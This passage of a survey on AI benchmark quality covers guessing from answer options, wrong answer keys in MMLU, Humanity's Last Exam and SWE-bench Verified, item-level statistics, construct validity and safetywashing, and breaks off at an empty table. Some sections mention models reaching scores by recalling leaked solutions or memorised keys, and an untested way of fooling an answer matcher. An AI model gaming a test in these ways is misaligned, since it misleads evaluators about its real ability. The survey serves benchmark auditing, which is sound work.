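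MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder than MMLU, and its creators used GPT-4 Turbo to raise the number of options from four to ten. That makes blind guessing less successful, but machine-written wrong options seem easier to recognise. Chandak and colleagues saw the same pattern in other tests with options written by language models.

Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone when it was prompted without fine-tuning, compared with 41% after fine-tuning. By the same formula, it exploited clues in about 14% of the items instead of 34%. The expectation about prompting was therefore partly right, at least for this small model, which used fewer of the clues when prompted but still used some.

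Filtering new tests has not stopped models from guessing answers from the options. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested models on 400 legal questions that had passed a filter meant to remove questions answerable from the options alone. GPT-5.6 still answered 52.4% of them correctly from the options, while DeepSeek R1 scored 23.1%, no better than chance. Both models reason at length before answering, so reasoning alone does not explain the difference. Making another model reason step by step raised its score only from 34.3% to 38.8%, which could be random variation.

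### Whether guessing the question is cheating

Two of the researchers behind the 2024 experiment later argued that answering correctly without seeing the question is not always a flaw. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 newer models on 1,000 questions from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Even without the solved examples included in the earlier prompts, all the models scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

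The researchers read 180 of the models' written explanations for ARC items. Some relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models used facts about the options, ruled out false statements, grouped similar options (such as three non-renewable resources), or guessed what the question was. The guessed question matched the original in 83% of cases where the model then answered correctly and 9% of cases where it answered incorrectly.

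These explanations may not describe how the models chose their answers. They passed three checks. In one, another model could usually predict the chosen answer from the explanation, but a plausible explanation made up after the choice might pass that check too. The questions could also have been in the models' training data, although none of the guesses matched an original question word for word.

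If the account is roughly right, its importance depends on what the test is supposed to measure. A model given three non-renewable resources and one renewable one as options has to distinguish the two kinds, so its answer is some evidence of scientific knowledge, but not of the ability to understand a question. The answer may also exaggerate that knowledge, because the options narrow down what the model needs to know.

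Item writers can remove some of the cues. One ARC item asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine without seeing the question because the other three options belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking multiple-choice tests, includes a routine check based on this distinction. It prompts a model to answer from the options alone and guess the missing question. It then prompts a judge to decide whether someone who could answer the guessed question could probably answer the real one. An item is more suspicious if the model answers it correctly without a good guess at the question.

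### Grading free answers instead

Chandak and colleagues prefer to remove the options. In their method, answer matching, the model being tested sees only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then compares that answer with the reference answer. This is easier than judging whether an answer is correct without a reference answer, because the second model does not have to solve the problem.

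They first tried this on hard problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark whose free-form answers a program can check reliably. The table shows how well other ways of grading Qwen2.5-7B agreed with that program, measured by Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does.

| Grading method | Agreement (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
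| DeepSeek v3 judges the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Small Qwen3 model compares the answer with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 compares the answer with the reference | 0.98 |

In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the program, the system had picked the right option but could not produce the answer itself. Even without clues, the options can help a model catch its mistakes. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models often solve a problem first and try again if their result is not on the list.

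The choice of method also affected rankings. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores fell by more than 20% when models were not given options, and some open models dropped several places. Grading cost no more than before, because models wrote shorter answers when they had no options to discuss.

Answer matching works only when a question has one correct answer and makes sense without its options. More than half of the items in MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond did not meet both conditions. The team also did not test whether a system could fool the matcher by giving several answers at once. Most importantly, the method relies entirely on the reference answer. The human graders used for comparison on these two benchmarks relied on the same reference answers, so their close agreement with the matching models does not show that either was right about the science.

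### Audits of the answer key

For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 5,700 in all. Where possible, the experts traced a question to its source. They recorded whether the question or options were unclear, whether none or several of the options were correct, and whether the key gave the wrong answer. More than 9% of the questions had a fault. After adjusting for subject size, the team estimated that 6.49% of the questions in the whole benchmark, about 900, were faulty.

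The faults were unevenly spread. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, and in about a third the key was wrong. Many of these were easy questions, so the errors probably arose when someone copied the questions from a textbook website. One econometrics item refers to an "equation 16" that appears nowhere in it. The key for one logic item marks one formula as correct and an equivalent formula as incorrect.

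Experts' agreement on whether a question was faulty ranged from a kappa of 0.64 to 1.0 in the five subjects where the team measured it. The effect of faulty questions on rankings is less certain. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first in virology when the team counted only sound questions, but there were only 43. It answered 40 of them correctly (93%), one more than the models in fifth place.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, built "platinum" versions of 15 older benchmarks, clean enough for a perfect score to be possible. They took up to 600 questions from each, gave them to several leading models, and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. In one contradictory GSM8K problem, a farmer has ten stalls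 and later divides his cows among "the twenty stalls".

Their paper puts GSM8K's error rate at 5%, but its own table lists 27 faulty questions out of 300, which is 9%. From each of three reading benchmarks, including SQuAD 2.0 and HotpotQA, they removed between 41 and 86 of 250 questions. These are minimum figures, because nobody inspected a question if every model agreed with the key. The clean versions also revealed real weaknesses. When asked what got full of ink after a person stirred coffee with a pen, most of the leading models of January 2025 answered the pen instead of the coffee.

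Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 very hard questions from specialists for *Humanity's Last Exam*. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used human experts and its own software to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It reported that published research directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

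The organisers ran their own check and estimated an error rate of 18%. They added that the rate on a health-focused subset would be 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to count against a question. Much of the disagreement over the error rate is therefore about how many experts must object. Even 18% is almost three times the estimate for MMLU.

FutureHouse blamed the wrong keys on the incentives behind the test, and a small calculation supports this. The organisers wanted questions that leading models got wrong. Suppose 5% of draft questions have a wrong key and models can answer 80% of the sound drafts. The filter then keeps a fifth of the sound drafts, or 19% of the total, but nearly all of the drafts with a wrong key, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Wrong keys would make up 5 / (19 + 5), or about 21%, of the finished test. Adversarial filtering has the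 same effect on any benchmark whose creators don't check the surviving questions carefully. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version of the exam that a team at Alibaba has since produced.

### A 5% error rate near the ceiling

Suppose a test of 1,000 questions has 50 wrong keys, and a system that makes a mistake on one of those 50 almost never gives the same wrong answer as the key.

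| System | Matches the key on 950 sound questions | Matches the key on 50 faulty ones | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 950 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Right 98% of the time | 931 | 0 | 93.1% |
| Right 96% of the time | 912 | 0 | 91.2% |
| Right on 96% of sound questions, has memorised the faulty keys | 912 | 50 | 96.2% |

The second system makes half as many mistakes as the third, but its error rate on the test is 6.9% compared with 8.8%, which looks like an improvement of only about a fifth. This distortion hardly mattered when models were scoring 50%, but it matters a great deal to someone choosing between two systems for work in which every mistake has serious consequences.

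The last row is worse, because a system that has seen the key scores higher than one that always answers correctly. Gema and colleagues found a possible sign of this in MMLU. In professional law and formal logic, some models matched the key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, which would be odd if they were working out the answers.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on the original GSM8K questions and second from the top on the revised ones. Most of the models probably scored so close together that a few dozen bad questions could decide the order.

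### Items that strong systems miss

Experts can't read every question in every benchmark, so Truong and colleagues look for suspicious ones in the results. If a question is sound, systems that do well on the whole test should be more likely to answer it correctly. The item-total correlation measures this. It is the ordinary correlation between systems' results on one item (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and their total scores. Here is an invented example with five systems:

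| System | Total score | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Item-total correlation** | | **0.87** | **−0.58** | **undefined** |

Item A behaves as it should. The two best systems miss item B and the worst one passes it, so an expert should check its answer key. Item C might be very hard or have a wrong key, but the correlation can't show which because every system has the same result.

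The reasoning behind the method starts from a common practice. People who report one average score assume that it captures everything the test can reveal about a system's ability. Truong and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the probability that system *i* answers item *j* correctly must have the form

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ))

where θ is the system's ability and z is the item's difficulty. Greater ability then raises the chance of success on every item, so no item-total correlation should be negative. If one is, either the item is faulty or it requires a different skill from the rest of the test. A sound item can therefore look suspicious in a benchmark that mixes several skills.

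The team used a related statistic, based on correlations between pairs of items, to pick the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, which experts then read. In the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 questions (84%) were faulty. The faults included wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording and errors in the scoring program. For one GSM8K problem that asks for a total price, the program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a Thai exam, the software that read the scanned pages had mistaken the numeral seven for a three.

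The method needs results from many different systems, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Few new tests have that many results. Stanford AIMS Lab's published table of results for Humanity's Last Exam covers 19 systems and 1,792 questions, but only 39% of its cells are filled, so each question has results from an average of seven or eight systems. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) proposes another statistic and a repeating procedure: score the items, have people review the worst, correct or remove the faulty ones, and score the systems again.

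### Programs that worked and failed

In coding benchmarks, the answer key is usually a set of tests that run the submitted program. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The system being tested reads a bug report and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Three software engineers checked each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

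OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem never mentions, so correct programs failed.
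- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem did not ask for. One set of tests covered three separate bugs, but the description mentioned only one.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which the team chose because they were hard for a model. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. If no system could solve those 82 legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, only 2.7 percentage points lower.

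A system can pass an unfair test if it has already seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these problems required an option called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the option from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies about the problems, and all three could reproduce details of some original solutions or problem descriptions.

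GPT-5 could see the solutions and had up to 15 turns to draw out an answer, so it might have given some of them away. OpenAI used a second model to check for this and read the strongest cases itself. The results show that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of exposure.

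### When the system is more reliable than the key

By late 2026, the same problem had reached research-level physics. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review answers that six benchmarks had counted as wrong. In three of the benchmarks, which draw on public exercises and exams, the model was at fault in only 4 of the 152 cases reviewed. One scoring program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key wrote the same value as √6P/18.

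When reviewers removed questions they judged faulty from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the number of questions fell from 202 to 116, and the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The model had about 96 correct answers before and 91 after, so the increase comes entirely from removing questions. Removing them was right if they were faulty, but the reviewers checked only questions that this model had failed in every attempt of an earlier run. Any sound question they removed by mistake would therefore tend to raise its score, and faulty questions that it had passed stayed in.

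The result for CMT-Benchmark, a set of problems about the theory of solids and liquids, is more convincing. The team kept 49 of its 50 questions after repairing 29 of them, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write its own programs, answered 49 correctly. It first appeared to miss several more, but when the researchers took those answers back to the specialists, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every case, Astra's answer matched the corrected one. The only problem it missed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other system solved it either.

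Wrong answer keys lower the scores of the best systems most. If four such errors had gone unnoticed, Astra would have scored 90% instead of 98%, with five apparent mistakes instead of one. The weakest system, which solved 21 problems, would probably have lost only one or two correct answers, or about 3 points.

They also change what a disagreement means. Suppose that 5% of the keys are wrong and that the system's mistakes are unrelated to them. Leaving aside the rare items on which both are wrong, the results are:

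| System's true error rate | Disagrees with the key on | Key is wrong in this share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23.0% of items | 17% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 84% |

Most of the strongest system's apparent error rate of 5.9% comes from mistakes in the answer key, so an examiner should suspect the key first when that system disagrees with it. The examiner can still reasonably assume that the weakest system is wrong when it disagrees with the key.

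If the organisers correct the key by simply adopting the best system's answers, some of the corrections will be right, but the system's mistakes will become permanent, and later systems will be scored on how well they agree with it. The physicists in both studies worked through the disputed problems themselves, which is a much better safeguard. Numerical answers also help, because two people or systems are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by accident.

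An AI system and an answer key can both give the same wrong answer because they share a source of error, such as a mistake in a published formula. Some of the specialists who wrote problems for TheoPhysEval had also used AI tools to solve them, so their answers were not fully independent of the systems being tested. Reviewing only the questions on which the system and the key disagree misses these shared mistakes, so experts also have to re-solve a random sample of the questions on which they agree.

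## 2021 to 2026: construct validity as a standard for benchmarks

A benchmark can have a correct answer key and no clues that give the answers away, and its scores can still fail to support the claims people base on them. Before 2021, critics mostly looked for faults in individual datasets. From then on, a growing number of papers used construct validity, a concept from psychology, to examine whether benchmark scores are evidence of the skills they are meant to measure.

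Many computer systems estimate something that nobody can observe, such as a person's risk of committing another crime, from something easy to record, such as arrests. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argued that a mismatch between the two causes many of the harms these systems do. In the same year, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues applied a similar argument to famous benchmarks in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a children's book about a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. They argued that a benchmark can't cover "general" language or vision ability either, because any set of tasks is a limited and somewhat arbitrary selection.

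In 2021, Bowman and Dahl, who had criticised adversarial filtering, proposed four criteria for a good benchmark. Only systems that do the task well across its whole range should score well. The labels should be accurate and unambiguous, and the test should be large enough to detect the differences that matter. The benchmark should also expose harmful social biases and give developers no reason to build biased systems. They thought that most benchmarks of the time did not meet these criteria.

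By 2025, some researchers were proposing whole procedures for validating benchmarks. Wallach and colleagues wanted evaluators to define a concept precisely in writing before choosing a test for it, so that others could dispute the definition separately from the test items. Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues proposed starting from the claim someone wants to make and working out what evidence it needs. A claim that a model can answer more questions like those in the test needs much less evidence than a claim that it can reason.

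### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues investigated how many benchmark creators follow practices of this kind. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then discarded papers that did not seem to introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 of those. The reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about each paper:

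| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| The definition is contested (share of those with a definition) | 47.8% |
| The paper offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| It compares results with other benchmarks of similar skills | 35.2% |
| It uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| The creators chose items partly for convenience | 27.0% |

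Reporting statistical uncertainty matters because many differences between systems are small. A score of 80% on 500 items has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points, so a reader who sees scores of 80% and 82% without margins of error may mistake a chance difference for progress.

The figure for evidence includes even papers whose creators only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. The paper also reports that 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on convenience sampling and "another 27.0%" relied on it in part, which would total 39.3%, but it later gives 27.0% as the overall figure.

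One result in the appendix is more favorable to benchmark creators. The reviewers judged a paper's claims consistent with its own definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in only 18. Perhaps most exaggeration happens later, when other people cite the scores, or perhaps many definitions are broad enough to cover almost any claim.

To check consistency, two reviewers independently coded each of 46 randomly chosen papers. Bean and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa that treats all possible answers as equally likely. The average over 30 questions was 0.524, which is moderate. Kappa was much lower for three of the questions behind the headline figures, so those percentages are rough. On whether a paper defines what it measures, the reviewers agreed 53.66% of the time. This measure puts chance agreement at 50% for a yes-or-no question, so kappa was only 0.073. Two people who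 each said "yes" at random 78% of the time would agree more often, about 66% of the time. Kappa was 0.122 for how the creators selected items and 0.317 for whether a definition is contested. The appendix also lists 225 contested definitions and 203 widely accepted ones, so contested definitions may be a slight majority.

Bean and colleagues acknowledge that by covering conference papers, their review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and that most papers had only one main reviewer. GPT-4o mini may also have discarded relevant papers. In a check on 50 papers, it kept eight of the nine relevant ones, but nine is too few to estimate reliably how often it missed one. More fundamentally, the reviewers assessed papers rather than test items, so a benchmark with a clear definition and careful statistics would look good in this review even if every item contained a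 clue to the answer.

### Eight recommendations, applied to GSM8K

From these results, Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations, each with a short checklist. They demonstrated them on GSM8K, the set of grade-school mathematics problems:

| Recommendation | What GSM8K's creators did | What the reviewers would add |
|---|---|---|
| Define the skill | Described it as informal reasoning on school problems with basic arithmetic | Find out how much each problem depends on reading and how much on logic |
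| Measure only that skill | Gave their own model a calculator | Let every model answer with an expression that the scoring program works out |
| Choose representative items | Gave writers varied prompts and had people check the problems | Include reworded versions of the same questions |
| State the limits of reused data | Wrote new problems | Nothing |
| Prepare for leaked items | No precautions mentioned | Keep some questions secret and put a traceable marker in the file |
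| Use statistics | Built a large test and reported standard deviations over several runs | Nothing |
| Analyse errors | No analysis | Sort the models' mistakes into types, as later researchers did |
| Justify the test's validity | Compared it with earlier mathematics sets | Explain how school problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

GSM8K does fairly well here, partly because people checked its problems before release, but Vendrow and colleagues later found many faulty questions in it. A creator can honestly report that people checked the items even if the checks were inadequate.

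The checklists also omit partial-input baselines. They include an analysis of wrong answers, but this can miss shortcuts because shortcuts produce right answers. The requirement to justify the choice of task might catch some of these cases. If Debatepedia's creators had needed to explain why a summary would change with the query, they might have noticed that it usually would not.

### Agreement and difference between tests

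The last recommendation includes comparing a benchmark with other tests. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described how to do this in 1959. Scores on a test should correlate with scores on other tests of the same skill (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of different skills (discriminant validity). Campbell and Fiske advised measuring at least two skills, each with at least two methods, because a shared method can also make the scores on two tests correlate.

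Here are invented correlations between four tests, taken across many models:

| | Arithmetic, multiple choice | Arithmetic, free answer | Reading, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arithmetic, free answer** | 0.75 | | |
| **Reading, multiple choice** | 0.70 | 0.38 | |
| **Reading, free answer** | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The two arithmetic tests correlate at 0.75, which is convergent evidence that they measure the same thing. But the multiple-choice reading test correlates more strongly with multiple-choice arithmetic (0.70) than with the other reading test (0.50), so it seems to measure skill at multiple choice at least as much as reading. Clues in the answer options would produce this pattern, because a model that is good at spotting them would score higher on both multiple-choice tests.

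Someone with only the two multiple-choice tests could not discover this. Scores on SNLI and MultiNLI could also agree closely for the wrong reason, if the systems had learned the clues common to both tests.

In practice, correlations between language model benchmarks are harder to interpret because almost all are positive. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and logic problems. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64. Correlations ranged from 0.11, between a task about sport and a puzzle about who is lying, to 0.93, between two tasks that require recalling the properties of listed objects.

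Much of this correlation comes from model size, since larger models tend to do better at everything. After Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the average correlation fell to 0.48. A correlation of 0.6 between a new mathematics test and an old one is therefore weak evidence that they measure a shared mathematical skill, because two unrelated tests might correlate just as strongly.

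### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used this kind of evidence to ask whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag. From these they calculated a single capability score for each model, using the weighted combination of benchmarks that varied most from model to model. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores. They then correlated it with the models' results on safety benchmarks, after adjusting those so that higher always meant safer:

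| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
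| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. By this standard, the top three safety benchmarks are hard to distinguish from capability benchmarks. A company could train a larger model, report a higher TruthfulQA score and present it as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

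Ren and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions don't provide enough information to answer, and a biased model will answer them with a stereotype. Other questions state the answer, and BBQ's creators included them only for comparison. Scores on this second set correlate with capability at 0.77, yet Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind used them as a safety measure.

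The choice of metric can have the same effect. A model is well calibrated if it is right on 70% of the questions for which its stated confidence is 70%. One common metric, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between confidence and result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. A model that is always 50% confident and right half the time scores 0.25. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores

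0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.09

Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate one gets a much better Brier score. Across the chat models, good Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a metric that isolates calibration error correlated with accuracy at only 0.20.

A benchmark can correlate highly with general capability and still measure what it claims to measure. A model that knows more will probably repeat fewer myths, so TruthfulQA scores could rise with capability even if the benchmark is a good test of avoiding misconceptions. The correlation is still a reason not to credit safety research with a higher score unless the developer can show a larger gain than increased capability usually brings. Comparing two versions of one model, with and without the safety training, would better show whether the training or capability raised the score.

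Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark is good. Random scores would not correlate with capability either. The figures are also imprecise because they are based on only 26 models. The 95% interval around Discrim-Eval's correlation of 0.33 runs from roughly −0.06 to 0.64. The sycophancy result is related to capability, despite its place among the "low" correlations. Its correlation of −0.67 is about as strong as that between two average capability tests, but in the opposite direction.

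### Rival accounts of validity

Researchers who think benchmarks need construct validity disagree about what it is. Freiesleben defends Cronbach and Meehl's view that a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relationships, like those between test X, tenseness and social class in their example. On this view, researchers should write down the network before they build a benchmark.

Freiesleben suggests basing a test of reasoning on an established theory of human abilities. The theory divides reasoning into narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and predicts that people who reason well also have good working memory. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check that it correlates with working memory but not with something theoretically distinct, such as emotional intelligence.

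If the correlations differ from those predicted, either the benchmarks or the theory could be at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature, but accepts that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in language models than in people. Having both explanations available makes the account hard to refute in practice, though a written prediction that turns out wrong is still more useful than no prediction.

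Denny Borsboom and colleagues (2004) give a simpler and stricter account, in which a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They argue that a correlation, however large, is not enough. Among children, for instance, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but shoe size is not a valid test of reading.

Freiesleben replies that nobody knows what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow operations such as addition, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. This is a serious problem for the causal account, but the account is right to treat shortcuts as a question about what produces the correct answers. Experiments that remove the evidence or rewrite the premise take a similar approach,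 since they show which parts of an item cause a model's answer, which a table of correlations cannot show.

Messick and, later, Michael Kane focused on the argument from a score to its use. Suppose a law firm wants to use SQuAD scores to choose a system for reading contracts. The firm has to assume that the scoring rule gives good answers high marks, that the system would score similarly on other Wikipedia questions, and that a system that reads Wikipedia well will also read contracts well. Each assumption needs its own evidence, and the last is the weakest. This approach suits people who must make a decision. Freiesleben objects that it does little to clarify what "reasoning" means, but also notes that Kane accepted the need for networks when a construct is this abstract. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and Salaudeen and colleagues combine them.

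A fourth view is that benchmarks can serve their main purpose, ranking systems, without construct validity. Moritz Hardt defends this view in the Max Planck Institute's essay on benchmarks. It helps explain how machine learning could advance for decades while relying on imperfect tests, because a developer choosing between two training methods mainly needs to know which is better.

However, rankings were wrong in several of the cases described earlier. ROUGE ranked BRIO above GPT-3 although readers preferred GPT-3's summaries, and DeepSeek-R1 rose from near the bottom to near the top on GSM8K after the questions were corrected. Even a reliable ranking doesn't show whether the best system is good enough for a hospital to use.

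The positive correlations that Kearns found strengthen Hardt's case because, if most tests rank models similarly, a flawed test may still put them in roughly the right order. But they also weaken it, because that order may reflect general capability, in which case a ranking on a "reasoning" benchmark is not evidence about reasoning in particular.

### Separating skill from size

Kearns tried to solve this problem with a statistical method called the structured capabilities model. It builds on factor analysis, which psychologists use to explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities. In human studies, the only causes in the model are the abilities and random error. Language models also have a known size, so Kearns added it as an influence on each ability:

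ability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

adjusted score = Σ (loading × ability) + error

A loading measures how strongly an ability is linked to a test. The error term covers features specific to one test, such as confusing instructions. The scores need adjusting because they follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, starting at the level of guessing and flattening near 100%.

In an ordinary factor analysis of the BIG-Bench Hard results, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared and correlated closely with model size. With the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The largest was most strongly linked to simple counting and parsing, the second to tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third to keeping track of several steps.

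A comparison in Kearns's thesis casts doubt on its conclusion that including model size removes an illusory general ability. A version with the adjusted scores but without model size produced almost the same factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The adjustment for the S-shaped curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, with little contribution from size. All three factors in the structured model also remain moderately related to size.

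Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one task at a time, estimating each model's abilities from the other 18, and using the weaker 80% of models to predict how the strongest 20% would do on the missing task. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a leading existing method and 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. The new method beat the existing one on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the average improvement came from a single task.

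The sample of 4,395 models is also less informative than its size suggests. An earlier study of the same leaderboard reduced 3,862 models to 591 because so many were redundant. Campbell and Fiske advised separating an ability from skill at a particular test format, but the analysis cannot do this because all 19 tasks are multiple choice. The method is a sensible way to combine two lines of research, but these results do not yet establish that it identifies real skills.

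### Rating what each item demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) started from what benchmark items require instead of from scores. They wrote 18 scales for these requirements, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding of other minds. Each scale runs from 0, for an item that doesn't require it, to 5 or more. They used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of items, its ratings agreed with the consensus of five people at 0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement.

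The ratings make it possible to compare a benchmark's contents with its name. A benchmark based on a civil service exam, whose creators describe it as a test of logical reasoning, also places considerable demands on most of the other abilities, so a low score could have many causes. By contrast, three benchmarks of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of demands that they can barely distinguish a good system from a better one.

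Zhou and colleagues then used the same scales to describe 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items that demand no higher level on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Adding harder questions to the test would lower its average score but should leave this figure about the same.

Comparing a model's abilities with an item's demands gives a prediction about that item. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail an item that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is only 2. The team made the actual predictions with a simple classifier trained on the ratings. They compared it with a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of each question. The score was how often each method gave a higher probability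 to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Items to predict | From demand ratings | From question text |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings' advantage is largest where prediction is hardest, which suggests that they capture something general about difficulty. But accuracy still falls on new benchmarks, especially for models that reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, it dropped from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71. The team attributes the drop to a shortage of very hard items, and today's much stronger models would need even harder ones. *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

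Models that reason at length did better than others on mathematics and logic, as expected, but also on items about other people's beliefs and feelings. The finding is tentative because only about 300 items tested this. If it holds, researchers who borrow a network from human psychology may be wrong to expect a low correlation between reasoning and social understanding in language models.

Demand ratings can miss shortcuts. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains that these ratings describe what a fully competent solver needs to answer correctly. GPT-4o would presumably rate an SNLI item as a test of inference even if the word "nobody" gave the answer away, because the clue is a pattern across thousands of items and can't be seen in any one of them. Zhou and colleagues have a separate scale for how easily someone could guess an answer, which covers the number of options and obvious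 cues, but probably not the many faint cues that a trained classifier can combine.

### The checks in order of cost

The table lists the main ways of testing a benchmark, from least to most effort. The order is approximate, since a check that needs results from many systems takes almost no effort if someone has already published them. A creator could run most of the first eight checks before release with little effort, and anyone who relies on a benchmark for an important decision should also have people read some of the items.

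| Check | Main cost | What it detects | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
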